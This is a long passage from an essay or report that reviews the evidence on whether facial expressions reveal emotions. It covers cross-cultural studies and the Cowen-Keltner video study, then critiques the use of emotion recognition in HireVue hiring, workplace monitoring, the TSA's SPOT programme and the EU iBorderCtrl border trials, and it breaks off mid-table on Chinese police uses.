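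The hardest objection to settle is that the studies may measure emotion inaccurately. If participants misreport their feelings, or an experiment causes a different emotion from the intended one, the measured link between face and feeling will probably be weaker than the real one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that any test is only as sound as its method of deciding which emotion is present. Faces may therefore reveal more than the studies can detect. However, a company trying to show that its software can read feelings would have the same problem.

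Newer work has not settled the disagreement. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) reports general agreement that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but calls the relationship weak and variable.

Following the same people over time can give stronger results. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* compared each player's feelings and expressions from point to point in competitive tennis matches. The correlation between their intensities was 0.58 for positive emotions after won points and 0.64 for negative emotions after lost points. This supports the complaint that Durán and Fernández-Dols missed something by leaving such designs out of their main analyses. But the tennis study grouped expressions only as positive or negative, so it doesn't show whether anger and disappointment look different on a player's face.

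## The six-million-video study and the case for universal expressions

Most emotion researchers think at least some facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere. Crivelli and Fridlund argue against this idea in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, but they cite a poll of hundreds of prominent researchers in which 80% supported it.

The idea comes from basic emotion theory, in which an event such as a threat triggers an emotion, and the emotion triggers an inherited pattern of facial movements. Supporters use the term "display rules" for the social rules that lead people to hide or change their expressions.

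### Ekman in Papua New Guinea

Paul Ekman looked for evidence of universal expressions in Papua New Guinea, among people who had had little chance to learn them from Western media. A recent review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, describes how he asked them to show what their faces would look like in various situations, such as the death of their child. Americans identified these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably identified expressions that Americans had posed.

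Most studies of this kind use forced choice. Participants pick an emotion word from a short list, or hear a story and pick one of several faces.

A participant who can tell only that a gasping face looks unpleasant and agitated can still rule out "happy", "surprised" and "sad". That leaves "afraid", "angry" and "disgusted", so a guess is right a third of the time instead of a sixth. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues raise this problem in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, and also note that the Fore, one of the groups Ekman studied, had no word for disgust.

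### Six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), Cowen and Keltner, with four co-authors at Google, used six million YouTube videos from 144 countries to find out which expressions people make in which situations.

The team trained software to analyze the videos because there was too much footage for people to watch. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that English-speaking raters in India made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long. They watched one highlighted face per clip and picked the expressions they saw from a list of emotion-related words. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the raters got no definitions or examples because the team wanted to know how an average person would perceive each face.

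The team then trained a network to predict the ratings. One part summarized the face in each frame, and another tracked how the face changed over the clip, because a face that looks angry for an instant may turn out to show awe or confusion. The researchers kept the 16 labels the network predicted best, including amusement, awe, concentration, doubt, pain and triumph.

A separate network identified the context. In the first experiment, which covered three million videos shot on phones, it used each video's title, description and images to recognize 653 contexts, such as weddings and weightlifting.

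The team then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context. Awe was associated with fireworks, amusement with practical jokes, triumph with sporting events, and concentration with studying and martial arts. Pain was associated with both weightlifting and music, so even in this study one expression could accompany very different situations.

### What 70% agreement means

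When the researchers compared 12 world regions, they found that 70% of the associations in each region were common to the others. To see what such a figure measures, take an invented example with two expressions and two contexts. Each number is the strength of an association:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Awe and fireworks | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Awe and weightlifting | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Pain and fireworks | 0.01 | 0.01 |
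| Pain and weightlifting | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Awe is associated with fireworks in both regions, but pain with weightlifting only in region A. The correlation between the two regions' columns is 0.71. Squaring it gives 0.50, so the regions share half of their variation.

The study compared 16 expressions across hundreds of contexts. Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture?* reports that the Middle East and India shared 85% of their variation with each other, but only 64% with the United States and 54% with Canada.

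The 70% figure describes how similar the regions' patterns are, not how strong the associations are. Dividing every number in the table by ten would leave the correlation at 0.71. It could be this high even if expressions of awe were only slightly more common at fireworks than elsewhere, as long as that was true in most regions. The figure is easy to misread. In an article, Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley makes the much stronger claim that people from different cultures share about 70% of the expressions they use in response to different situations.

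### Why six categories may be too few

Cowen and Keltner think the six basic emotions leave out much of what people express. In earlier research, people reliably reported feeling dozens of other emotions, such as awe and relief. The six categories accounted for less than a third of the systematic variation in their responses.

The video study also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combination of expressions that best matches some combination of contexts, then looks for a second match unrelated to the first, and so on. If faces conveyed only how pleasant (valence) and how agitated (arousal) someone seemed, about two combinations should be enough to account for the links between expressions and contexts. The team found distinct associations for all 16 expressions, and these held across the world. This is probably the study's best evidence that expressions carry more detailed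 information than valence and arousal.

Cowen proposes a "semantic space" instead of a short list of emotions. It is a map with many dimensions on which a face can show a blend of, say, amusement and awe. Researchers would use statistics to find how many dimensions there are and which ones cultures share. Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* lists some rival claims that researchers could test. People in different cultures might agree only on valence and arousal, or also on specific emotions such as amusement. They might instead agree on simpler judgments, such as whether something was unexpected.

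### Barrett's objection to the labels

In a commentary for *Nature*, Barrett praised the study's use of real-life videos but criticized its labels. The raters chose words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl", so the network learned from their interpretations of the facial movements. All the raters came from one country. They also saw the faces in context, and a rater who sees a stadium may choose "triumph" because of the stadium.

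In the second experiment, which used another three million videos, the team identified contexts only from the words that accompanied each video, so the faces couldn't affect the context labels. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker. However, the expression labels still reflected the raters' interpretations.

The finding doesn't depend on the emotion words, which is the best reply to the complaint about them. If we rename "awe" as "expression 7", expression 7 is still associated with fireworks in most of the world. The raters' beliefs can't have made people in other countries move their faces that way.

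This reply works only if the network learned to detect facial movements. If the raters relied on stadiums to identify triumph, the network might have learned to treat caps, face paint or outdoor light as signs of it, and these are also common at sporting events in many countries.

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), including Cowen, who was by then at the company Hume AI, reduced this risk in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. They had 5,833 people in six countries copy expressions from 4,659 photographs, which produced 423,193 new expressions. The participants also rated the expressions for 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. The researchers then trained a network to predict these ratings from facial movements while ignoring people's appearance and surroundings, and found 28 distinct dimensions. The study answers much of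 the objection about context and raters from a single country, but the participants still rated faces with emotion words.

Cowen and Keltner's study can show that certain expressions are more common in certain contexts, but not what the people in the videos felt, because nobody asked them. A fan with a "triumph" expression might be relieved that the match is over or performing for the camera. Cowen told Scientific American that the team doesn't know what people feel from their facial movements and doesn't claim to infer it. He added that the same expression at sporting events might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

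Cowen also acknowledges that all the cultures in the study had internet access, so some expressions may have spread through global media. He notes that Western European patterns did not dominate, and that Indonesia and the Philippines were closest to the world average. Studies of more isolated societies are a better test of whether global media spread these expressions.

### Sorting faces with the Himba

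In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) asked Americans and Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of posed expressions into piles. The researchers first introduced some participants to the expected emotion concepts and gave others no emotion words.

Without the words, the Americans' piles partly matched the expected categories, but the Himba participants' piles did not. Both groups' piles came closer with the words, although large differences remained. Gendron and colleagues conclude that people's perception of emotion depends on their culture and the concepts they have in mind. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also reports little evidence of universal perception in two studies in northern Tanzania.

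The online essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that each way of having people sort faces can provide good evidence for only one side. If participants get the emotion words first, the researcher may be teaching them the categories. If they get no instructions, they may sort by something else even if they recognize the expected emotions, just as someone who sorts playing cards by color can still tell hearts from diamonds.

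Researchers have a similar dispute about voices. Disa Sauter, Ekman and two colleagues reported that Himba listeners could match sounds to emotions. Gendron (2015) describes experiments in which Himba listeners could tell positive sounds from negative ones but couldn't identify the specific emotions. Sauter and her colleagues replied that a reanalysis of their data ruled out the positive-negative distinction as the explanation for their results.

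### The gasping face in the Trobriand Islands

Crivelli and Jarillo learned the local language and spent months living in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea before testing anyone. They and their colleagues then showed 68 children and adolescents six photographs, five of posed expressions and one of a neutral face, and asked each participant to touch the face of the person who felt a particular emotion. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. For comparison, 113 children in Madrid did the same task.

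| Emotion named | Expected face | Spanish participants who chose it | Trobriand participants who chose it | Most common Trobriand choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Smile | 100% | 58% | Smile |
| Sadness | Pout | 98% | 46% | Pout |
| Fear | Gasp | 93% | 31% | Gasp |
| Disgust | Scrunched nose | 83% | 25% | Gasp (29%) |
| Anger | Scowl | 91% | 7% | Gasp (30%) |

The Trobriand participants chose the gasping face about equally often for fear, disgust and anger, as one would expect if they saw it as unpleasant and agitated but not as a sign of any specific emotion. Crivelli and colleagues found that valence and arousal explained most of the pattern.

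The figure for happiness may be low partly because 23% of the Trobriand choices were the neutral face, an option missing from the earlier studies. The team also tested 36 children on Matemo Island in Mozambique, showing some of them videos instead of photographs. These children matched smiles to happiness 56% of the time and the other expressions to the expected emotions 22% to 53% of the time.

In a second project, *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents which of four people was about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face. The most common Spanish choice was the scowl, with 47%. If a program labeled the gasping face "fear", most of these Trobrianders would probably consider that a serious mistake.

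### How defenders of universality reply

Kret and Straffon (2018), in *Reply to Crivelli et al*, argue that "gasping" is the wrong name for the face in the photographs. In a real gasp, the mouth is open and relaxed and mostly hides the teeth. In these photographs, the corners of the mouth pull back and expose the teeth. This resembles the bared-teeth face of other primates, which may have evolved from movements that precede a bite. Kret and Straffon find similar faces meant to frighten in art from many cultures, including images of Medusa and gargoyles on medieval churches.

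This gives a plausible reason for the Trobrianders' choice and suggests that their reading isn't unique to them. It doesn't explain why the Spanish adolescents, who saw the same photographs, chose the scowl more often than any other face. It also conflicts with the standard list of expressions, in which this face means fear. Kret and Straffon broadly agree that researchers should be cautious about assigning universal emotions to faces.

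The psychologist Jessica Tracy also defended Ekman's findings, telling Suttie (2017) that a great many studies in different cultures had produced similar results. She had found that people blind from birth could produce an expression of pride despite never having seen one. In an earlier study in Burkina Faso, Tracy and a colleague found that participants chose the expected emotion 47.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The rate ranged from 30% for fear to 84% for happiness.

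Sauter questions whether Crivelli's results are consistent. The Trobriand participants chose the gasping face for anger 30% of the time in the first project but 56% in part of the second. Both figures are still far above those for the scowl, 7% and 6%.

In a reply to Barrett, Keltner and a co-author point out that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. The smile is the strongest candidate for such a set, since it was the most recognizable expression in the Trobriand Islands and Burkina Faso.

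Part of the dispute is over how much agreement counts as universal. Defenders of universal expressions often stress that people do better than chance, while critics want most people to give the expected answer. Crivelli and Fridlund note that about 90% of people worldwide are right-handed, yet nobody calls right-handedness universal.

### Expressions as social signals

Alan Fridlund began his career as a supporter of basic emotion theory and wrote papers with Ekman. In *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (2015), Fridlund explains why he came to think that faces don't express emotions at all. On his view, people move their faces to influence others, much as animals use signals. They smile to invite friendship or play, pout to ask for help, and scowl to warn someone to back off. They can do any of these in various emotional states.

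One objection is that people also smile when they are alone. Fridlund replies that they may still have others in mind, for example when they imagine a conversation. He tested this by observing people's smiles in different social conditions, including with a friend in the room and alone but believing a friend was taking part elsewhere. Their smiling changed with the real or imagined company.

Ekman responded by accepting that people may follow display rules even when alone. This saved the theory but weakened some of its older evidence. Ekman had compared the expressions of Japanese and American participants in private and in company. He argued that they made the same faces in private because no display rules applied there. If display rules can apply in private too, culture may also have shaped those similar faces.

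The Trobriand results are awkward for Fridlund as well. Crivelli and colleagues asked another 36 adolescents to match faces to social motives instead of emotions. Fridlund's list of typical meanings predicts that they would choose the scowl for a threat and the gasping face for submission, but only 6% and 11% did. Crivelli and Fridlund can reply that a face has no fixed meaning and that its function depends on the people and the situation. But a theory that lets a face's meaning vary this way is harder to test, unless it predicts when people will make that face.

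### When does a bowler smile?

Bowling provides such a prediction. A bowler who gets a strike sees the pins fall first and only then turns around to face friends. The three views make different predictions about the smile:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory | The smile starts when the bowler sees the strike and feels happy, unless a display rule suppresses it. |
| Barrett's view | There is no standard response. Happy bowlers smile, shout or keep a straight face, depending on the person and the situation. |
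| Social-signal view | The smile starts when the bowler turns to face the others. |

*A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays* (Young, 2018) describes a study in which bowlers smiled when they turned to look at the other players, not at the moment of triumph. This fits the social-signal view best. Judo winners' smiles similarly depended more on interacting with the audience than on how happy they said they were.

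The result doesn't settle the matter, because seeing friends celebrate might make a bowler happier. A better test would also film people bowling alone, tell half of them that friends were watching by video, and ask everyone how happy they felt after each strike. If equally happy bowlers smiled more when they thought they had an audience, happiness alone couldn't explain the difference. Supporters of basic emotion theory could still appeal to display rules, but they would need to say beforehand which rule applied and what effect it should have.

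## Hiring and workplace monitoring

HireVue, a Utah company, became the best-known seller of software that scored job applicants partly by their faces. Its platform recorded video of applicants answering set questions, and in 2014 it added an automated assessment. By 2019, more than 100 employers were using the assessment and it had analyzed over a million applicants, as Harwell reported in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019).

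### How facial movements entered a score

A standard 30-minute HireVue assessment had about six questions and could produce up to 500,000 data points on an applicant's words, voice and facial movements. Nathan Mondragon, the company's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, told Harwell that facial action units could make up 29% of a score.

To build a scoring model for a particular job, HireVue had the employer's current staff take the assessment, including high and low achievers. It compared their recordings with their results at work, such as how well they met sales quotas. Applicants scored higher if they looked and sounded like the successful employees. The employer received a report on traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", and the software placed each applicant in a high, medium or low tier. Hilton's head of recruitment said its recruiters rarely needed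 to look beyond the highly ranked applicants.

A model built this way can penalize an expression without labeling it as an emotion. For example, if a company's best call-center agents rarely lowered their brows during the assessment, an applicant who scowls while straining to hear a question could lose points. But according to Harwell, the system also used facial movements to measure how excited applicants seemed about a task, which is much closer to emotion recognition.

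### Does the emotion predict job performance?

Scoring applicants by their emotions depends on two easily confused claims: that a face shows what the applicant feels, and that this feeling predicts how well the applicant would do the job.

Recognizing an applicant's emotions is different from predicting job performance. A recruiter might correctly see that an applicant is nervous, but nervousness in front of a webcam may have little to do with being a good accountant. Facial movements might also predict performance without revealing a feeling. For example, someone who can smile on request at a camera may be able to do the same for hotel guests.

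In a 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues found that the evidence that an individual's face shows a particular emotion is weak. Barrett told Harwell that she was strongly skeptical of HireVue's system for the same reason.

HireVue's published studies compare assessment scores with job performance. They don't test whether an applicant's emotions predict performance, and the best-documented scores use only words. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021) reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 between interview scores and various job-related outcomes. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues) reports an average correlation of 0.24 with performance across five groups of employees, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance. A correlation of that size could still help an employer choose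 among thousands of applicants, but it isn't evidence for analyzing faces. All of Leutner's co-authors and most of Liff's worked for HireVue.

HireVue also argued that software is more consistent than people. Its chief technology officer pointed out that recruiters reject applicants for their shoes or their looks. That criticism is fair, but a program can also apply a bad criterion consistently, such as rejecting everyone who scowls. Liff's team measured consistency and found that repeated assessments of the same people correlated at 0.72 on average. Hilton's executives said automated interviews had helped cut the company's average hiring time from six weeks to five days. Neither figure measures whether the software picked better employees.

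In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, independent researchers Hickman, Bosch and colleagues tested whether video interviews can reveal personality by training models on words, voices and nonverbal behavior from mock interviews. Liff and colleagues report that these models predicted interviewers' ratings of personality twice as accurately as they predicted people's ratings of themselves. The study concerns personality rather than emotion, but it shows the same gap between how people come across and what they report about themselves.

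### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) accused HireVue of both unfair and deceptive business practices, which are banned under a federal law that the FTC enforces.

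The deception charge was about HireVue telling applicants that it didn't use "facial recognition". Most people would take that term to mean identifying someone by their face, but EPIC quoted a broader FTC definition that includes software that analyzes the shape of a face to predict expressions or emotions.

A practice is unfair under the law if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. EPIC argued that the assessments caused people to lose jobs and privacy, and that applicants couldn't meaningfully challenge a score they never saw. It also alleged that HireVue hadn't ensured its assessments were accurate, reliable or valid. HireVue maintained it had done nothing illegal.

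### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

In *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), announced that the company would no longer use visual analysis in its hiring algorithms. Zuloaga wrote that software had become so much better at analyzing language that nonverbal data no longer added significant predictive power. Maurer (2021) reports in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company had already stopped using it in March 2020.

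In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), Zuloaga said nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive said this contribution wasn't worth the concern about possible bias. Liff and colleagues cited earlier research as further reason to use only text. That research had found that nonverbal data could increase differences between groups, that some facial models worked less well on darker skin, and that applicants might react badly to having their faces analyzed.

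It may seem strange that facial movements could make up 29% of a score but add so little. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a score for an applicant's words has a correlation of 0.30 with job performance, and a score for facial movements has a correlation of 0.15. The two scores also have a correlation of 0.40 with each other, because enthusiastic applicants tend both to smile and to use enthusiastic words. Together, they explain this share of the variation in performance:

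R² = (0.30² + 0.15² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.091

Words alone explain 9.0% of the variance (0.30²), and adding the face raises this to only 9.1%. The best formula still gives the face about 11% of the total weight, so facial data can change who gets an interview while barely improving the predictions.

HireVue's stated reason was therefore about predicting performance, and the company did not say that faces fail to reveal emotions. Zuloaga announced the change together with an outside audit of one assessment for early-career jobs, but the audit covered fairness and bias, and HireVue had made its decision separately.

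HireVue now states in *Better hiring science means better hiring results* that its AI scores a transcript of what applicants say, not their facial expressions, body language or tone of voice. An undated HireVue help page lists facial expressions and eye movements among about 25,000 data points, but the page probably predates this approach.

### The CVS lawsuit

Massachusetts bars employers from giving job applicants lie detector tests. Brendan Baker, who applied to the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021 and wasn't hired, argued that his HireVue interview was one.

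Baker's lawyers cited interview questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" in their *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023). They also quoted a HireVue blog post that promoted video interviews as a way to "scale your lie detection". The state's definition covers devices that merely purport to help detect deception or judge honesty, so a company's marketing could matter more than whether its product works.

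Baker also alleged that HireVue sent the videos to Affectiva, an emotion-recognition company whose software tracked anger, fear, joy, contempt and smirks. The lawyers' main source for this was slides from 2016, which are weak evidence about an interview in 2021. HireVue told The Boston Globe (2023) that it had eliminated visual and audio analysis. But HireVue had said the 2020 change applied to all new assessments, so CVS may still have been using an older one.

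In *Baker v. CVS Health Corp* (2024), a federal court refused to dismiss Baker's claim that CVS had failed to give applicants a required notice about lie detector tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can't Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024). Baker settled his individual claims in July 2024, as Mealey's reported in *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024). The settlement left open whether an AI-scored interview counts as a lie detector test.

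Other applicants have since sued employers under the same law, and Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) describes a growing number of class actions. Every job application in the state must include the notice, so an employer can break this rule without using AI or testing anyone's honesty.

### Illinois's video interview law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in January 2020, requires employers to explain to applicants how the AI works and get their consent before using it to assess them. HireVue supported the law.

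Neither requirement makes an employer show that the software works, and an applicant who needs the job may feel unable to refuse. State representative Jaime Andrade Jr., who co-sponsored the bill, worried that employers might not consider people who declined. The European Union's workplace ban and California's AB 1883 go further by restricting emotion inference itself.

### What employers use to monitor staff

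News reports about emotion monitoring at work often mix products in use with ideas that may never become products. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that patent records show Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in data on workers' emotions. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, reports that the companies' patent applications cover the analysis of voices, gestures and facial expressions. Companies file patent applications to protect ideas, so an application doesn't show that any employer uses the technology.

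Ordinary monitoring is much better established. The research firm Gartner estimates that about 60% of large companies use software to monitor their employees' work, according to InternetUA. Such software can record keystrokes, screen activity and location without any judgment about emotion.

Some newer products analyze language instead of faces. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) claims that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat. Burger King has announced headsets with a chatbot that checks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Checking for polite words doesn't show whether a cashier feels friendly.

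There appear to be no documented cases from 2025 or 2026 of an employer using a general vision-language model to score applicants or staff from video. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a recruiter could upload a few frames to an ordinary chatbot without buying a special product or telling the applicant.

### How applicants and workers react

About 70% of people in a Pew Research Center survey opposed emotion recognition at work, according to an InternetUA article that doesn't give the survey's date or question wording. The article also quotes the psychologist Tara Behrend, who warns that feeling constantly watched can increase anxiety and contribute to burnout. Workers may also start controlling their faces to get better results from the software. The cameras would then record more posed expressions, which are an even worse guide to what someone feels than spontaneous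 ones.

Applicants already try to perform for the software. About a dozen people who had taken HireVue's assessment told Harwell that it felt alienating and dehumanizing. Others looked for advice online, where one person suggested gluing googly eyes to the webcam to make eye contact easier. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a study which found that AI interviews change how applicants behave, and that the AI can't tell when they exaggerate their qualifications.

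### Driver-fatigue cameras

The strongest safety argument for analyzing workers' faces comes from trucking. InternetUA reports that some trucks have cameras that use Visage Technologies software to check the driver's face for signs of fatigue or lost concentration.

Whether a monitoring system infers emotion depends on what it reports. An alarm that sounds whenever a driver's eyes stay closed for two seconds doesn't infer emotion, because it detects only that the eyes are closed, not why. The alarm is useful whether the driver is tired, sad or ill, since a truck going 90 kilometers per hour covers 50 meters in those two seconds.

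A program that reports "drowsy" infers a hidden state, but most people wouldn't call drowsiness an emotion, although the EmoNet-Face benchmark includes fatigue among its 40 emotion categories. Drowsiness is also easier to check than anger. Researchers can keep volunteers awake for a known number of hours, then measure how slowly they react or how often they drift out of their lane in a simulator. There is no comparable check for anger, and a program that reports it also has all the problems of interpreting a scowl.

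A camera that monitors drivers for fatigue could raise a false alarm when a driver squints into the sun. Even an accurate camera may not prevent crashes if drivers ignore its alerts or switch it off. A trucking company could test whether the cameras reduce crashes by installing them in randomly chosen trucks and comparing those trucks' crash rate with that of the others.

AI monitoring can lead to legal disputes even when it doesn't label emotions. The law firm Willkie (2025) describes a court-approved class settlement over an in-vehicle recorder that used AI to predict distracted driving. Employers could also take footage recorded to detect closed eyes and ask a VLM whether the driver seems resentful.

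## Border checks, policing and public surveillance

Police and border officers usually care about a traveler's emotions only as clues to whether the traveler is lying or planning a crime. They treat fear or stress as a warning sign.

Suppose a traveler's eyes widen and lips stretch when a border officer asks about a suitcase, and a program reports "fear". Even if most people who saw the face would agree with that label, to conclude that the traveler is smuggling something, the officer would still have to assume that the traveler really is afraid, that the fear comes from telling a lie, and that the lie hides a crime.

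Innocent people have many reasons to be afraid during a police or border check. A traveler may worry about missing a flight, misunderstanding a question in a foreign language, or attracting suspicion because of race or religion. A refugee may have fled police violence at home. The check itself can be frightening, especially for someone who knows that a camera is being used to detect fear. But a smuggler who has crossed the same border many times may be calm.

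Lying is easier to study than emotion in one respect, because researchers can tell some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth, and so know who is lying without relying on observers' opinions. But a volunteer who lies on request, with nothing to lose, may behave differently from someone lying to a real border officer.

### SPOT at US airports

The most expensive well-documented attempt to find dangerous travelers by their behavior was Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which used trained people instead of AI. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, began testing it in October 2003.

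The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has reviewed SPOT several times. In *Aviation Security* (2010), GAO criticized TSA for expanding the program nationwide before checking its scientific basis. A follow-up report, *Aviation Security* (2013), put spending since 2007 at about $900 million. By then, about 3,000 behavior detection officers worked at 176 airports.

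The officers worked in pairs, watching the security line for signs of stress, fear or deception. They typically watched a passenger for less than 30 seconds. They learned 94 signs, most of which remain secret, and each was worth a number of points. If a passenger's total passed a threshold, the officers searched the passenger's belongings and asked casual questions, which took 13 minutes on average. If the total then passed a second threshold, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

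GAO examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies of deception. People who judged from behavior alone were right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. People trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better. In experiments, liars moved their hands and feet less, the opposite of what many people expect.

SPOT also had a harder task than detecting lies, because it was meant to find people who intended to do harm. In 2008, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, looked into this for the Department of Defense and found no scientific evidence that signs of fear or nervousness reveal what someone is going to do. JASON also warned against counting captured drug smugglers as evidence that a program can catch terrorists.

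The best evidence for SPOT came from a 2011 study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department. It compared 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT with 71,589 selected at random. Those selected by SPOT were more likely to be "high-risk", for example because they had forged documents or illegal items, or because police arrested them.

The study sensibly compared SPOT with random selection, but GAO considered the results inconclusive. The officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, so they may have checked them less carefully. Airports also joined the study at different times of year, when different kinds of passengers were traveling. Even without these flaws, the study would mainly have shown that SPOT finds forged documents and contraband, not attackers.

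Such a comparison can also mislead if it doesn't account for passengers' appearance. GAO describes a 2010 study of a similar program abroad, in which passengers selected for their behavior were more likely to need further questioning than those selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behavior with others of similar physical appearance. They concluded that the original result came more from profiling than from observing behavior.

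SPOT faced the same accusation. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, cites SPOT officers who told The New York Times that passengers were pulled aside because they were Hispanic, or Black and expensively dressed.

GAO recommended that TSA limit SPOT's funding until it had better evidence, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA behavior-monitoring program may not be worth the cost, GAO says* (2013), TSA's head, John Pistole, didn't want to remove a layer of security that might identify the next attacker. Representative Bennie Thompson objected to funding programs "with the hope that they will work".

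Behavior detection continued on a smaller scale. In fiscal year 2016, it employed the equivalent of 2,393 full-time officers at 87 airports and cost about $186 million, according to the travel blog post *US GAO says TSA BDO program is BS*. TSA had cut its list of behavioral signs from 94 to 36, mostly by combining or rewording them.

### iBorderCtrl

Of the 25 SPOT officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were subjective. Software can at least apply the same rule to everyone. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) make a similar case for their own system in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, arguing that human observers get tired and disagree with each other.

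Their system was part of iBorderCtrl, a project the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019 to make checks on non-EU citizens at its land borders faster and more thorough. Travelers would log on at home, upload a picture of their passport and answer questions from an animated border guard while a camera recorded them. The software would give border officers a score for how deceptive each traveler seemed. ARTICLE 19 reports trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

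The software worked in several steps:

1. Neural networks found the head, the eyes and other features in each frame of video.
2. Other networks detected the state of each feature, such as whether the left eye was half closed.
3. The program summarized how 38 measurements of this kind changed over a short period.
4. A final network turned the summary into a score between −1 and +1, which the program converted into "truthful", "deceptive" or "unclassifiable".

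The program therefore never had to label a face "afraid", but it still depended on a link between lying and a state of mind. O'Shea and colleagues assumed that lying causes stress, mental effort, attempts at self-control or delight in fooling someone, and that these affect how people move. But an honest traveler can also be stressed or think hard about an answer.

The researchers recruited 30 volunteers to train and test the system, according to their paper's abstract. Some gave their real identities and packed a suitcase with harmless vacation items, while others acted out a deceptive scenario. The volunteers then answered interview questions from a still picture of a border guard with a synthetic voice.

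The Intercept (2019) reports a test on 32 people that was 75% accurate. The group had more men than women, and more white Europeans than Asian or Arabic participants. The scientists hoped to reach 85% accuracy, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

A test of 32 people leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 75% means the system was right about 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 87%. The volunteers also had no real contraband and no risk of being turned away at a border. If the system wrongly flagged a quarter of honest travelers in actual use, it would flag 25,000 of every 100,000 honest travelers.

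The project's coordinator, George Boultadakis, said iBorderCtrl would collect "biomarkers of deceit". The phrase suggests a bodily sign of lying, like a blood marker for a disease, but O'Shea and colleagues write that no single feature is a good indicator and only combinations of features over time are useful. They also reject the evidence for using micro-expressions, very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal hidden emotions, to detect lies at borders.

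A journalist who tried the system got a false positive, according to the headline of Statewatch's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. One wrong result doesn't give an error rate, but outsiders had few other ways to check the technology. The Intercept reports that researchers who requested the project's documents received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the EU agency that had refused to release some of the documents. In *Breyer v Research Executive Agency* (2021), the EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal but allowed the agency to withhold information to protect the commercial interests of the project's partners. The EU's highest court dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

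Minkin and Brandner argue in *Borderline decisions?* that automatic deception detection at EU borders lacks justification. EU law has since banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, but it treats border and police uses as high-risk instead of banning them.

### What Chinese police have reportedly bought

According to ARTICLE 19, Chinese police academies and technology companies have cited SPOT and iBorderCtrl as successes without mentioning the criticism. One article about the Chinese company Alpha Hawkeye claimed the company's product could screen a person for $0.80, compared with $20 for SPOT, but gave no source.

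ARTICLE 19 studied 27 Chinese companies that work on emotion recognition, ten of which sell it for public security. Police can use these products to pick out suspicious people in a crowd, to watch someone they already suspect, or to question a suspect. Many of the products combine facial expressions with voice, posture or an estimate of heart rate. An interrogation program from the company CM Cross rates a person's tension and may recommend "additional inspection".

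The report names several police customers and trials:

| Company | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Xinktech | Sold an interrogation system to police and prosecutors in Beijing, Xinjiang and five other provinces |
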